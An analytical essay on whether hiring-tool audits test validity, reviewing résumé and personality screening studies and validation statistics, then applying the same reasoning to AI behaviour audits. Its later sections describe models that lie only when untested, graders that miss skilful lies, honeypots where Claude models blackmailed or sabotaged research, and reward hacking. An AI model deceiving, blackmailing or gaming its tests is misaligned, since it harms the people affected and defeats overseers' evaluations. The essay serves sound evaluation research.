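*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile and that employers can use to rank candidates. The researchers, who included Stoyanovich and Schellmann, collected résumés and profiles from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. They ran these through the tools between November 2020 and September 2021. The subscriptions cost about $3,000. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent.

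Both tools score four traits from a system called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. The DiSC website does not recommend using DiSC scores to screen job applicants.

Rhea and colleagues measured stability in two main ways. Rank-order stability means that people come out in the same order each time. They measured it with Spearman's rank correlation and required at least 0.90, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Absolute stability means that neither version of the input tends to score higher. They checked this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests whether the differences between paired scores lean in one direction.

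A tool can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If every PDF scored exactly ten points higher than the same résumé in plain text, the rank correlation would be 1, but an employer that received résumés in both formats would favour the people who sent PDFs.

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
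| A LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, scored again a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

(The Humantic AI figures for LinkedIn profiles against résumés come from only the 27 people whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, so they are imprecise.)

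Two people's steadiness scores in Crystal rose from about 30 to about 60 when the researchers submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and two other people's fell by about half. The median scores hardly moved because the rises and falls roughly cancelled out. A bias audit could therefore have produced much the same impact ratios from either file type, even though individual applicants' scores depended on which one they sent.

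Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but when a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, it apparently scored the LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé. It also linked that profile to any email address in the résumé. When the researchers later submitted files containing only such an email address, the tool returned the linked account's personality profile. Adding the LinkedIn address also shifted the general level of several trait scores, so Humantic AI failed the absolute test for this change too.

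Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool can be considered a valid personality assessment. That is right for decisions about individuals, but the scores could still contain some information despite the low correlations. If a résumé and a LinkedIn profile were equally good sources, a correlation of 0.23 between their scores would be consistent with a validity as high as about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Alternatively, the résumé scores might be decent and the LinkedIn scores worthless. The results do show that one candidate's résumé score should not be compared with another's LinkedIn score, a comparison both vendors allowed.

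The students were a narrow group, and the products may have changed a lot since 2021. The researchers did not calculate selection rates, so nobody knows whether these two tools would have passed a bias audit.

### A stable score can still ignore the job

Choosing a tool for its stability alone would be a mistake. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others. They presented each candidate's facts in five ways: as bullet points, with added padding, in paragraphs, in prose polished by AI, and in a jumbled layout like that left by a bad file conversion. Each program scored one résumé at a time, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates.

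| Scoring program | Pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed with the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 49% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B, a small language model | 64% | 41% |

Keyword matching was by far the most stable of these programs, but it was no better than chance at picking the stronger candidate. Its stability was partly due to the test design, because the rewritten résumés kept most of the key phrases. Still, an auditor who tested only for stability would have recommended the least useful program.

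The 30% and 41% figures probably overstate the harm a little. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two were equally qualified, so it matters less which one came out ahead. An employer hiring for some jobs, such as copywriting, might also want a well-written résumé to score higher, though no employer should want a score to depend on a faulty file conversion.

### Sending résumés to the wrong job

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the mid-2025 free versions of eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, for both bias and basic competence. Some platforms offered both a quick model and a slower one that reasons first, which made 13 models in all. Webster asked each model to act as an experienced recruiter and rate a résumé from 1 to 100.

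The first experiment used three invented résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager, and a weak one for a senior vice president of fraud prevention. Three professional recruiters gave them average scores of 76, 55 and 33. Webster submitted each résumé under 18 names associated with Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and also without a name. Any difference between a résumé's ratings had to come from the name or from chance.

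In the second experiment, Webster sent each nameless résumé to the two wrong jobs as well as the right one. Webster measured how much the match between résumé and job affected a model's ratings using omega squared (ω²), which estimates the share of variation in the ratings that the match accounts for. Webster then wrote two résumés for a restaurant worker applying to be a finance director, one plain and one full of finance terms used absurdly. The second included claims such as having overheard, while delivering food, executives discussing working capital.

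The table compares the quick versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the models with the highest and lowest ω².

| Test | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when the résumé has a man's name (finance, HR, fraud) | 0.0, +0.7, −4.2 | 0.0, 0.0, −3.2 |
| Change in score when the résumé has a woman's name (finance, HR, fraud) | +0.2, +1.0, −4.1 | 0.0, 0.0, −2.9 |
| HR job, HR résumé | 83 | 92 |
| HR job, fraud résumé | 61 | 92 |
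| HR job, finance résumé | 24 | 89 |
| ω² for matching résumé to job | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Finance job, restaurant worker | 10 | 15 |
| Finance job, restaurant worker with finance terms | 10 | 92 |

In the first two rows, both models treated men and women nearly identically, and adding a name lowered only the weak résumé's score, by a few points. Someone who ran only the name test would have had little reason to prefer one model to the other. The remaining rows show that ChatGPT could tell an HR manager from a finance manager but Grok, for practical purposes, could not.

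Grok gave the plain restaurant résumé only 15, so it could detect at least some mismatches. But its scores seem to have depended more on the vocabulary of office work than on the particular job. In its explanation for the 92, it described the applicant's exposure to conversations about PepsiCo's snacks business as a significant advantage.

### The illusion of neutrality

Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality". A system that cannot distinguish between candidates gives similar scores to every group, and people mistake its incompetence for fairness. Webster proposes "dual validation": employers should have evidence of both fairness and competence before using a tool. The competence tests could be as simple as scoring the mismatched and keyword-stuffed résumés, though Webster adds that passing them shows only that a model "clears a low floor of basic discernment".

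A name test, however, changes only the name on a résumé, whereas a bias audit compares real applicants, who differ in much more than their names. If an employer used Grok to screen people who all had office experience, nearly everyone might score about 92, and the impact ratios would be close to 1. (Under New York's method for scores, identical scores would put nobody above the median, and the impact ratio would be zero divided by zero.) But if one group used much more business jargon than another, a tool that rewards jargon could fail the audit.

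The proposal does not depend on how common the illusion is. A mismatch test takes an afternoon and needs no demographic data, so employers have little excuse to skip it.

### How strong is Webster's evidence?

The contrast between ChatGPT and Grok is large enough to be convincing for those models and résumés. The broader claim that several models looked fair because they were incompetent has much weaker support, since Grok is the only clear case. The keywords also misled the slower version of Mistral's Le Chat, which rated the two restaurant résumés 10 and 89.5, but names lowered its ratings of the weak résumé by about five points.

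The figures for the other models also warrant caution. Le Chat's slower version has an ω² of only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with Webster's report that it rated mismatched résumés about 37 points lower on average. On that simpler measure, every model except Grok marked down mismatches by at least 30 points. One appendix table, probably by mistake, lists significant gender effects for Grok on two résumés for which other tables show no effect at all.

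Webster describes Grok's ratings as unstable, which seems to be a misreading. The evidence is its intraclass correlation of 0.083, where 1 would be perfect. This statistic is roughly

variation between résumés / (variation between résumés + variation between repeated ratings)

If a model gives almost every résumé the same score, the top of this fraction is close to zero, and so is the intraclass correlation, however consistent the model is. Grok gave all three nameless résumés exactly 92 every time, and its typical error across all the résumés was 3.6 points. Gemini's slower model had a larger typical error, 6.5 points, but an "excellent" intraclass correlation of 0.95, because its scores for different résumés were so far apart. Grok's main problem was that its scores hardly varied between résumés, which averaging repeated ratings would not fix.

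Webster worked alone, with three main résumés, one prompt and a few ratings of each version. The platforms were consumer chatbots rather than hiring products, and their makers have since replaced the models. Webster discloses working as a contractor for Microsoft while writing the paper. Microsoft owns Copilot, one of the platforms tested, but Webster collected the data before starting that work and has published it. These limitations don't cast doubt on the Grok result, but they make the study a poor basis for estimating how many tools have the same problem.

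### Do newer models still fail?

The extreme failure appears to be uncommon, but milder versions persist. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They started with a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates whose résumés suggested different races or sexes. A model could choose either candidate or abstain, and abstaining was the right answer for the equally qualified pairs.

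The ranges in the table cover résumés written by two different AI models. The last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

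Llama 3.3 70B shows a milder form of the illusion. It was almost perfectly neutral between equal candidates, but it also abstained in many pairs where one candidate was better. A model that always abstained would get 100% in the last column. Gemma had the opposite problem. It found the better candidate when the gap was wide, but it usually picked someone even when the candidates were equal.

The strongest models did well, and about nine in ten of their errors were abstentions, so an employer can pass those cases to a person. They did somewhat worse on real résumés from an online forum. GPT-5 chose the better software engineer in 87% of those cases, down from 94%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, and the best models now are probably better at this.

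*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used similar résumés to test four newer models whose weights anyone can download. The results depended heavily on the form of the question. The models generally detected missing qualifications when asked for a score out of 100, but often failed to when asked whether to shortlist or reject the candidate.

For example, when a résumé for a software engineering job lost three required qualifications, a model called MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that used only the shortlist decision would have been using a screen that ignored those requirements. Roy and colleagues also varied the surnames to suggest different castes and found no significant average effect in any of the four models, so the models would have passed a name test.

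The order of the résumés also mattered. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés together, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer could avoid this by having the model score each résumé separately, or by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed answer as a tie.

These results mean an employer has to test the exact set-up it plans to use, including the prompt and the form of the answer. A good result for MiniMax-M3's scores would have been misleading about its shortlist decisions. None of the three 2026 studies retested Grok, so they don't show whether its newer versions have the same problem.

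### The job advertisement might be wrong

Castleman and colleagues call their main measure "criterion validity", but they did not compare anything with job performance. They assumed that the qualifications in the advertisement matter, and measured whether a model's assessments reflected them. The assumption is sensible for testing whether a model can read a résumé, and it lets outsiders run the test without an employer's data.

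Even a perfect score on a test of this kind doesn't prove that a tool is valid. A language model would have scored 100% by flawlessly enforcing Duke Power's diploma requirement, which the company adopted without studying whether it predicted job performance.

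## What would an audit have to add to test validity?

To test validity, an audit would have to establish which attribute the scores are supposed to measure, whether the job requires it, and whether people with higher scores go on to do the job better. An auditor would work through seven steps.

1. State what the tool measures and which decision the employer will base on it.
2. Analyse the job.
3. Check that the scores reflect the construct.
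4. Test reliability.
5. Correlate scores with a sound measure of performance, using people whose data did not train the model.
6. Test whether a given score predicts the same performance in every group.
7. Repeat the tests when the model changes.

Psychologists broadly agree on these steps. In *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection* (2023), SIOP holds AI tools to the same standards as older tests. It asks for scores that are consistent, job-related, fair and predictive of performance, and for enough documentation to let someone else check this. In *Auditing the AI auditors*, Landers and Behrend (2023) describe 12 components of an audit in three categories: the model, how people present and understand information about it, and matters that affect everything else, such as the quality of the research behind a developer's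 claims. Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to follow these standards during development and independent auditors to do so afterwards, according to Purdue University's *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*.

### From a claim to a test

Suppose a parcel company wants to use a game sold as a measure of planning to choose dispatchers, who assign drivers to routes. The claim that the game measures planning is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that applicants with higher scores plan routes better, and that the difference is large enough to justify interviewing only the top 30%.

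*A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) offers a matrix for getting this far. The auditor records the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which the employer uses it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption behind it, and that assumption's "epistemological roots", meaning where it came from and what critics have said about it. The stage matters because tools feed into one another. If software has already screened the dispatchers' résumés, the game has to work among the people who are left.

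Sloane and colleagues filled in the matrix for four products using public information. Codility's coding tests are based on the assumption that doing well on a coding test predicts job skills, and pymetrics' games on the assumption that gameplay predicts success at work. The second assumption needs much more evidence because games, unlike coding tests, usually do not resemble the work itself. They also argue that checking whether a tool works as intended is not enough if the intention rests on a false premise, such as that a face reveals trustworthiness.

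The "roots" entry is less useful because an employer cannot learn from it whether a game predicts dispatchers' performance. Sloane and colleagues trace pymetrics' approach to eugenics, through the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. That history is a good reason to examine the claim closely. Sloane and colleagues call the matrix a proposal that still has to be tried in practice.

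For the job analysis, someone watches dispatchers at work, interviews them and their supervisors, and has them rate how important and frequent each task is. This might show that the hardest part of the job is calming drivers and customers when a van breaks down. Even a perfect measure of planning would then cover only a small part of the job. The analysis can also suggest a better test, such as having applicants plan a morning's routes. Sackett and colleagues find that methods designed around a particular job tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality.

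To check whether the game measures planning, the auditor compares players' scores with their scores on established planning tests and with measures of things the game should not measure, such as speed with a mouse. The auditor should write down beforehand which results would count against the game, so that nobody can explain away a poor one.

The less reliable a test is, the more applicants would get a different result if they took it again. Suppose half of applicants pass and scores follow a bell curve. If scores from two sessions correlate at 0.72, the figure HireVue reported for its interviews, about 24% of applicants would pass one session and fail the other, compared with about 14% at a correlation of 0.90.

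### How many people does it take?

The parcel company could measure a dispatcher's performance by the share of parcels that arrive on time, adjusted for how difficult the area is. Many companies have only supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues complain that researchers often don't explain what such ratings cover. They also cite estimates by Zhou and colleagues that overall performance ratings have a reliability of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. If ratings of managers have a reliability of 0.46, a tool that correlates at 0.30 with managers' actual performance would correlate at only about 0.20 with those ratings.

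The number of people needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))]² + 3

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation is r.

| What the study has to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.30 | 85 |
| Correlation of 0.20 | 194 |
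| Correlation of 0.10 | 783 |
| Correlation of 0.20 among applicants, when the employer hires only the top fifth of scorers | About 870 hires |
| Correlation of 0.30 in one group and 0.10 in another | About 360 in each group |

The fourth row is so high because range restriction shrinks a correlation of 0.20 among all applicants to about 0.095 among the top fifth. The company would do much better to collect applicants' game scores, ignore them when hiring, and compare them with performance a year later. It would then need 194 hires instead of 870.

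Few companies have 194 dispatchers. With 50 dispatchers, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.49, so the game could be useless or excellent. Small groups within a large company pose the same problem. If 19 of 194 dispatchers are Asian and the correlation among them is 0.20, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.60. The company could therefore have decent evidence that the game works overall but almost none that it works for Asian applicants.

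### Does a score mean the same thing in every group?

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting any given score, whatever their group:

P(score | construct, group) = P(score | construct)

Differential prediction is what the SIOP Principles call predictive bias: people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group. To look for it, a researcher usually fits an equation such as

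performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

Here group is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If c is not zero, the prediction needs a different starting point for each group. If d is not zero, the same increase in score predicts a different change in performance in each group.

Suppose the pass mark in the parcel company's game is 50, scores have a standard deviation of 10, and a dispatcher's expected on-time rate is 80% plus 0.2 percentage points for each point of planning ability. Group B passes much less often than group A. This could be because unfamiliar controls lower each member's score by six points, or because group B's members plan less well on average.

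| | Group A | Group B, if the controls cost six points | Group B, if planning ability is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average planning ability | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Average score | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Share who pass | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected on-time rate of someone who scores 50 | 90.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |

A bias audit gives the same result in both cases, but the last row distinguishes them. If the controls cause the score gap, a group B applicant who scores 50 plans as well as a group A applicant who scores 56, and the scores understate group B's planning ability. The vendor should then fix the controls, which would make the game more valid and fairer. If the groups differ in planning ability, the employer has to consider whether another valid method would have less adverse impact.

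A study that reported only the correlation within each group would miss the problem with the controls, because subtracting six points from everyone's score in a group doesn't change the correlation. Finding the problem takes a lot of data. If scores correlate with on-time rates at 0.30 within each group, a study would need about 480 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 1.2 percentage points.

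Measurement invariance doesn't guarantee equal prediction, either. The table assumes that the game measures planning without error. Suppose instead that its reliability is 0.70 and that group B's lower average ability is real. A score of 50 is further above average in group B, so group B applicants who score 50 are more likely to have been helped by luck. Their expected planning ability is 48.2, compared with 50 for group A applicants with the same score, so they would perform slightly worse on average, even though the game treats equally good planners alike. An auditor who looked only at performance might wrongly conclude that the game favours group B, so the audit needs the third step as well as the sixth.

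Hilliard and colleagues describe a framework by Tay and colleagues for finding such problems in a model's training data, features and outputs. Raghavan and colleagues also want vendors to monitor differential validity, which occurs when a test ranks members of one group more accurately than members of another.

### Why keep the bias audit?

A validation study inherits any bias in its measure of performance. Suppose two groups of equal size do a job equally well, but supervisors rate one group half a standard deviation lower on average. A tool that detects only which group someone belongs to would correlate at 0.24 with those ratings, which happens to equal the average correlation in HireVue's five studies. Most studies with 200 employees would find a correlation of that size statistically significant.

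A test for differential prediction would not help, because the scores correctly predict how supervisors rate each group. But if an employer interviewed the top half of scorers, it would interview nobody from group B, and a bias audit would show an impact ratio of zero.

The auditor could also have caught this by calculating the correlation within each group, which would be zero. That check would not catch subtler bias. If supervisors mark down people with a certain accent, and some members of each group have it, a tool that detects the accent will appear to predict performance within both groups. Replacing ratings with objective performance measures may not solve the problem if supervisors also give some dispatchers harder routes.

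In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science that an algorithm used to choose US patients for extra care predicted their future costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* argues that an audit that begins only after an institution has chosen what to predict may approve an unequal policy. In hiring, the auditor should therefore examine the performance measure before calculating any correlation with it.

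A bias audit is also much quicker. An employer could do one after a month of using a tool, while a good validation study might take a year or more.

### After the model changes

A vendor might retrain a model, adjust it to reduce adverse impact, or replace the language model it runs on. Showing that the old and new scores are similar is not enough to show that the new scores predict performance as well as the old ones did. If the old scores correlated with performance at 0.24 and with the new scores at 0.95, the new scores' correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.53. It would probably be close to 0.23, but the similarity doesn't prove that. If the old and new scores correlated at 0.99, the range would narrow to between 0.10 and 0.37.

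If the vendor has kept the original recordings or game data, with the employees' consent, it can run them through the new version and compare the scores with the performance data it already has. This is far cheaper than a new study. The developers must not have trained the new version on data from these employees, and the auditor should repeat the group comparisons. A change in the job is harder to deal with, because old performance data may no longer describe good work.

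### Using evidence from other jobs

A small employer usually has to rely on studies done elsewhere. This is reasonable if the jobs involve similar tasks, the applicants are similar, and the employer uses the same version of the tool for the same kind of decision. A study of dispatchers at another parcel company would be quite good evidence for the game, but a study of warehouse managers would not be, even though their work also involves planning.

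Raghavan and colleagues explain that when vendors pool data from several companies, their estimates become more precise but less tailored to any one client's needs. At the other extreme, some vendors offered to find people who would fit a particular team. Data from a team of eight would not be enough to validate a model built for that team.

An employer can also combine its own small study with earlier ones. Suppose studies of similar jobs found an average correlation of 0.24, and the true values varied between employers with a standard deviation of 0.10. The parcel company then finds a correlation of 0.05 among its 50 dispatchers. Weighting each source by its precision gives an estimate of about 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.34. The local result lowers the estimate only modestly because 50 people provide little information. With 1,000 dispatchers, the same local result would lower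 it to about 0.07. Sackett and colleagues recommend considering local and published evidence together, and refer to work by Newman and colleagues on this kind of calculation.

They also suggest looking at how much a method's validity varies. Structured interviews have a higher average validity (0.42) than questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds scored against performance data (0.38). But in about one setting in ten, validity falls below 0.18 for the interviews and below 0.26 for the questionnaires. A small employer that cannot run its own study might sensibly choose the questionnaire. For a new kind of game, there may be no earlier studies to rely on.

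### Is it reasonable to require this?

A small employer could not afford to validate a tool properly for every job. The vendor could run one study for many clients with similar jobs, as vendors already do with bias audits. It could start with cheap outside tests to rule out tools that can't distinguish an accountant from a nurse before beginning a year-long study. Enforcement would have to be strong enough to make compliance worth the cost. Hilliard and colleagues calculate that an employer that used a tool for only five days, with no audit or notice, might face $13,000 in fines under New York City's law, possibly less than the price of a bias audit. Many employers would ignore a more expensive requirement with the same fines.

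Employers already want tools that work, but a requirement to test validity is still needed because they can't easily tell whether they have one. A company that replaces one useless test with another will see no change in the quality of its staff, and it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Rejected applicants suffer much of the harm from a bad test and have no say in choosing it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* expresses similar doubt that the market will produce careful work on fairness, since careful work costs more, and the same is probably true of validity.

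Many of today's auditors lack the expertise to test validity, as the computer scientists who audited pymetrics acknowledged about themselves. But industrial psychologists have done this work for decades, and one of them, Landers, reviewed HireVue's validity evidence in 2020. Sloane and colleagues want psychologists, other social scientists and historians to work alongside lawyers and data scientists. A psychologist and a statistician could handle most of the seven steps, while the computer scientists could concentrate on whether the software works as documented.

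Vendors also guard their data, but an auditor can correlate scores with performance using only the scores and the employer's performance records, without the source code. This part of a validity audit can therefore be less intrusive for the vendor than the audit pymetrics accepted. The construct and the training data are harder to examine from outside. A bill introduced in New York State in 2023, S7623, would require auditors to identify the attributes and modelling techniques a tool uses and to assess whether they are scientifically valid ways of evaluating job performance. Hilliard and colleagues, who work for a company that sells audits, note that the bill did not protect trade secrets. They suggest copying the EU's Digital Services Act, which binds auditors to professional secrecy. That seems sensible, provided the auditors can still publish their conclusions and sample sizes.

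A validity requirement might also push employers back to older tests, some of which have large group gaps. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, job knowledge tests have a validity of 0.40 and a Black–White gap of 0.54 standard deviations, and work samples have a validity of 0.33 and a gap of 0.67. But integrity tests, which are used to predict problems such as theft and absence, have the same estimated validity as cognitive tests and a gap of only 0.10. Structured interviews predict performance even better, and their gap is also fairly small. An employer that had to show both validity and selection rates would have good reason to choose methods like these.

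New tools would still be at a disadvantage, because there has been less time to collect evidence on them. Regulators could allow a trial period in which employers collect a tool's scores without using them to reject anyone, though this would take up some of the applicants' time.

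## Do audits of AI behaviour have the same gap?

Audits of AI behaviour can have a similar gap. When a developer tests a language model for honesty, bias or safety, the test itself may not measure the trait it is named after. In a hiring audit, by contrast, the bias auditor counts who passes, which is fairly easy to do correctly, and the doubt is whether the hiring tool measures anything.

A hiring tool is valid if evidence supports using its scores to choose employees, whereas an honesty test is valid if evidence supports using its results to judge how honest a model is. The test's validity doesn't depend on how good the model is at anything else.

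### Three reasons for a low count

Suppose an auditor gives each of three models 1,000 chances to gain something by lying, and each model lies ten times. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Lies in the honesty test | Lies successfully when told to | Lies in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 20% |

Only model A has shown much sign of honesty. Model B can't lie well even on request, so its low count of lies probably reflects inability, and a more capable successor might lie more. Model C lies often, but only in situations the test doesn't cover or when nothing suggests it is being tested.

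Model B resembles the random hiring tool that passes a disparate impact test, and the résumé screener that looked neutral because it couldn't tell candidates apart. An auditor can easily detect the problem by asking the model to lie and checking how well it lies. Model C is much harder to detect because someone would have to find unlabelled lies in ordinary conversations.

### Constructs and proxies

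In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied construct validity, an idea from the social sciences, to computer systems. They argue that many harms arise when a developer confuses a construct with the proxy used to measure it. For example, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending learns from arrest records. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so a score could predict arrests accurately and still be misleading about crime.

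Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. The table applies them to an honesty test.

| Part | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the questions look like a sensible test of honesty? |
| Content validity | Do they cover every relevant kind of dishonesty, including misleading omissions? |
| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with those of other honesty tests? |
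| Discriminant validity | Do the results differ from those of, say, a general knowledge test? |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict how often the model deceives people in use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results change as theory predicts, for instance when someone trains the model to deceive? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once developers or regulators rely on the results? |

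Honesty tests often have trouble with discriminant validity. A model that repeats a popular myth may be dishonest or just misinformed, so a test that counts false statements partly measures knowledge. Consequential validity also matters because a developer who relies on a test has a reason to train models to do well on it.

Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct whose meaning people dispute. Two people can agree that an impact ratio is 0.90 and disagree about whether it measures fairness. A bias audit under New York's law therefore leaves open the validity of both the hiring tool and the fairness measure. An employer could settle whether the tool predicts performance with a large enough study, but no study can settle whether "fair" ought to mean equal selection rates.

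### How carefully do researchers design benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and recorded how each benchmark's developers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%, so a lead of three or four points may be due to chance.

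The review's checklist for designers covers both the statistics and the link between the tasks and the trait. The link is harder to check. A benchmark with 100,000 questions would give a very precise score but could still measure something other than the trait.

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels of measurement. For deception, they might look like this:

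1. The background concept is everything people mean by "deception".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as saying something false in order to change what the user does.
3. The measurement instrument is a set of 500 scenarios with rules for grading the answers.
4. The measurements are the grades for particular answers.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that machine learning researchers tend to go from a broad concept, such as deception, straight to a test for it without first defining it precisely. If one laboratory's "deception test" counts false statements and another's counts misleading omissions, a model that never says anything false but leaves out inconvenient facts will do well on the first test and badly on the second. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the laboratories disagree about how the model behaves or about what "deception"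 means. The paper also calls for people from outside machine learning to take part in debates about such definitions.

Researchers have also begun to borrow psychologists' statistical checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts tests of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. The logic is the same as for interview scores. If two honesty benchmarks correlated at only 0.3 with each other across models, but each correlated at 0.8 with a mathematics benchmark, both would probably be measuring general ability more than honesty.

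Many benchmarks come with too little information for outsiders to judge them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, graded one of eight recent benchmarks as verified and three as flawed. The other four came with too little information for a verdict. Those four are like hiring tools whose vendors say nothing about validation, and it would be wrong to count them as flawed.

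### When a model does the grading

People can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so auditors often have another language model grade them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these graders. It associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. Averaging several grades cannot remove systematic errors.

The share of answers that a grader flags as lies is

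flagged = (share of lies caught × true rate) + (share of honest answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

A grader that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest answers would flag about 3.8% of the answers from a model that lies 1% of the time. Most of these flags would be false alarms. If another model lies 5% of the time but so skilfully that the grader catches only 20% of its lies, the grader would flag about 3.9% of its answers, and the two models would look about equally honest.

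Auditors could correct for this by having people check a sample of each model's answers, including ones the grader passed. Checking only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not missed lies. The problem may be worse in audits where AI also writes the scenarios or plays the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how errors compound across the stages of such evaluations.

### Training on cases like the test

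Anthropic has tested its Claude models with honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) averaged the results of three honeypots, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on various kinds of data to see which reduced its misbehaviour.

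| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

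The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test, but not on other evaluations. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, although none of its training conversations put the assistant itself in a dilemma.

A commercial model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

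A 1% blackmail rate on honeypots is weaker evidence after the model has been trained on honeypots. Pymetrics' good impact ratios on its own reference sample were uninformative for the same reason. The honeypot case is somewhat worse, because an impact ratio of 0.9 is still correct for the sample, whereas a low blackmail rate matters mainly as a sign of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AI. The honeypots may therefore have partly measured how the model continues a story. Even so, a model that acts out a story with access to a company's email can do real damage.

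The separate audits are tests too, and Anthropic designed them. Their results are evidence that training on honeypots generalized poorly, but a model could do well on both the honeypots and the audits and still misbehave in ways that neither covers. The experiments also used only older models, which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenarios, so that the pretraining data could not include descriptions of them.

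### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of misconduct. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. It might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

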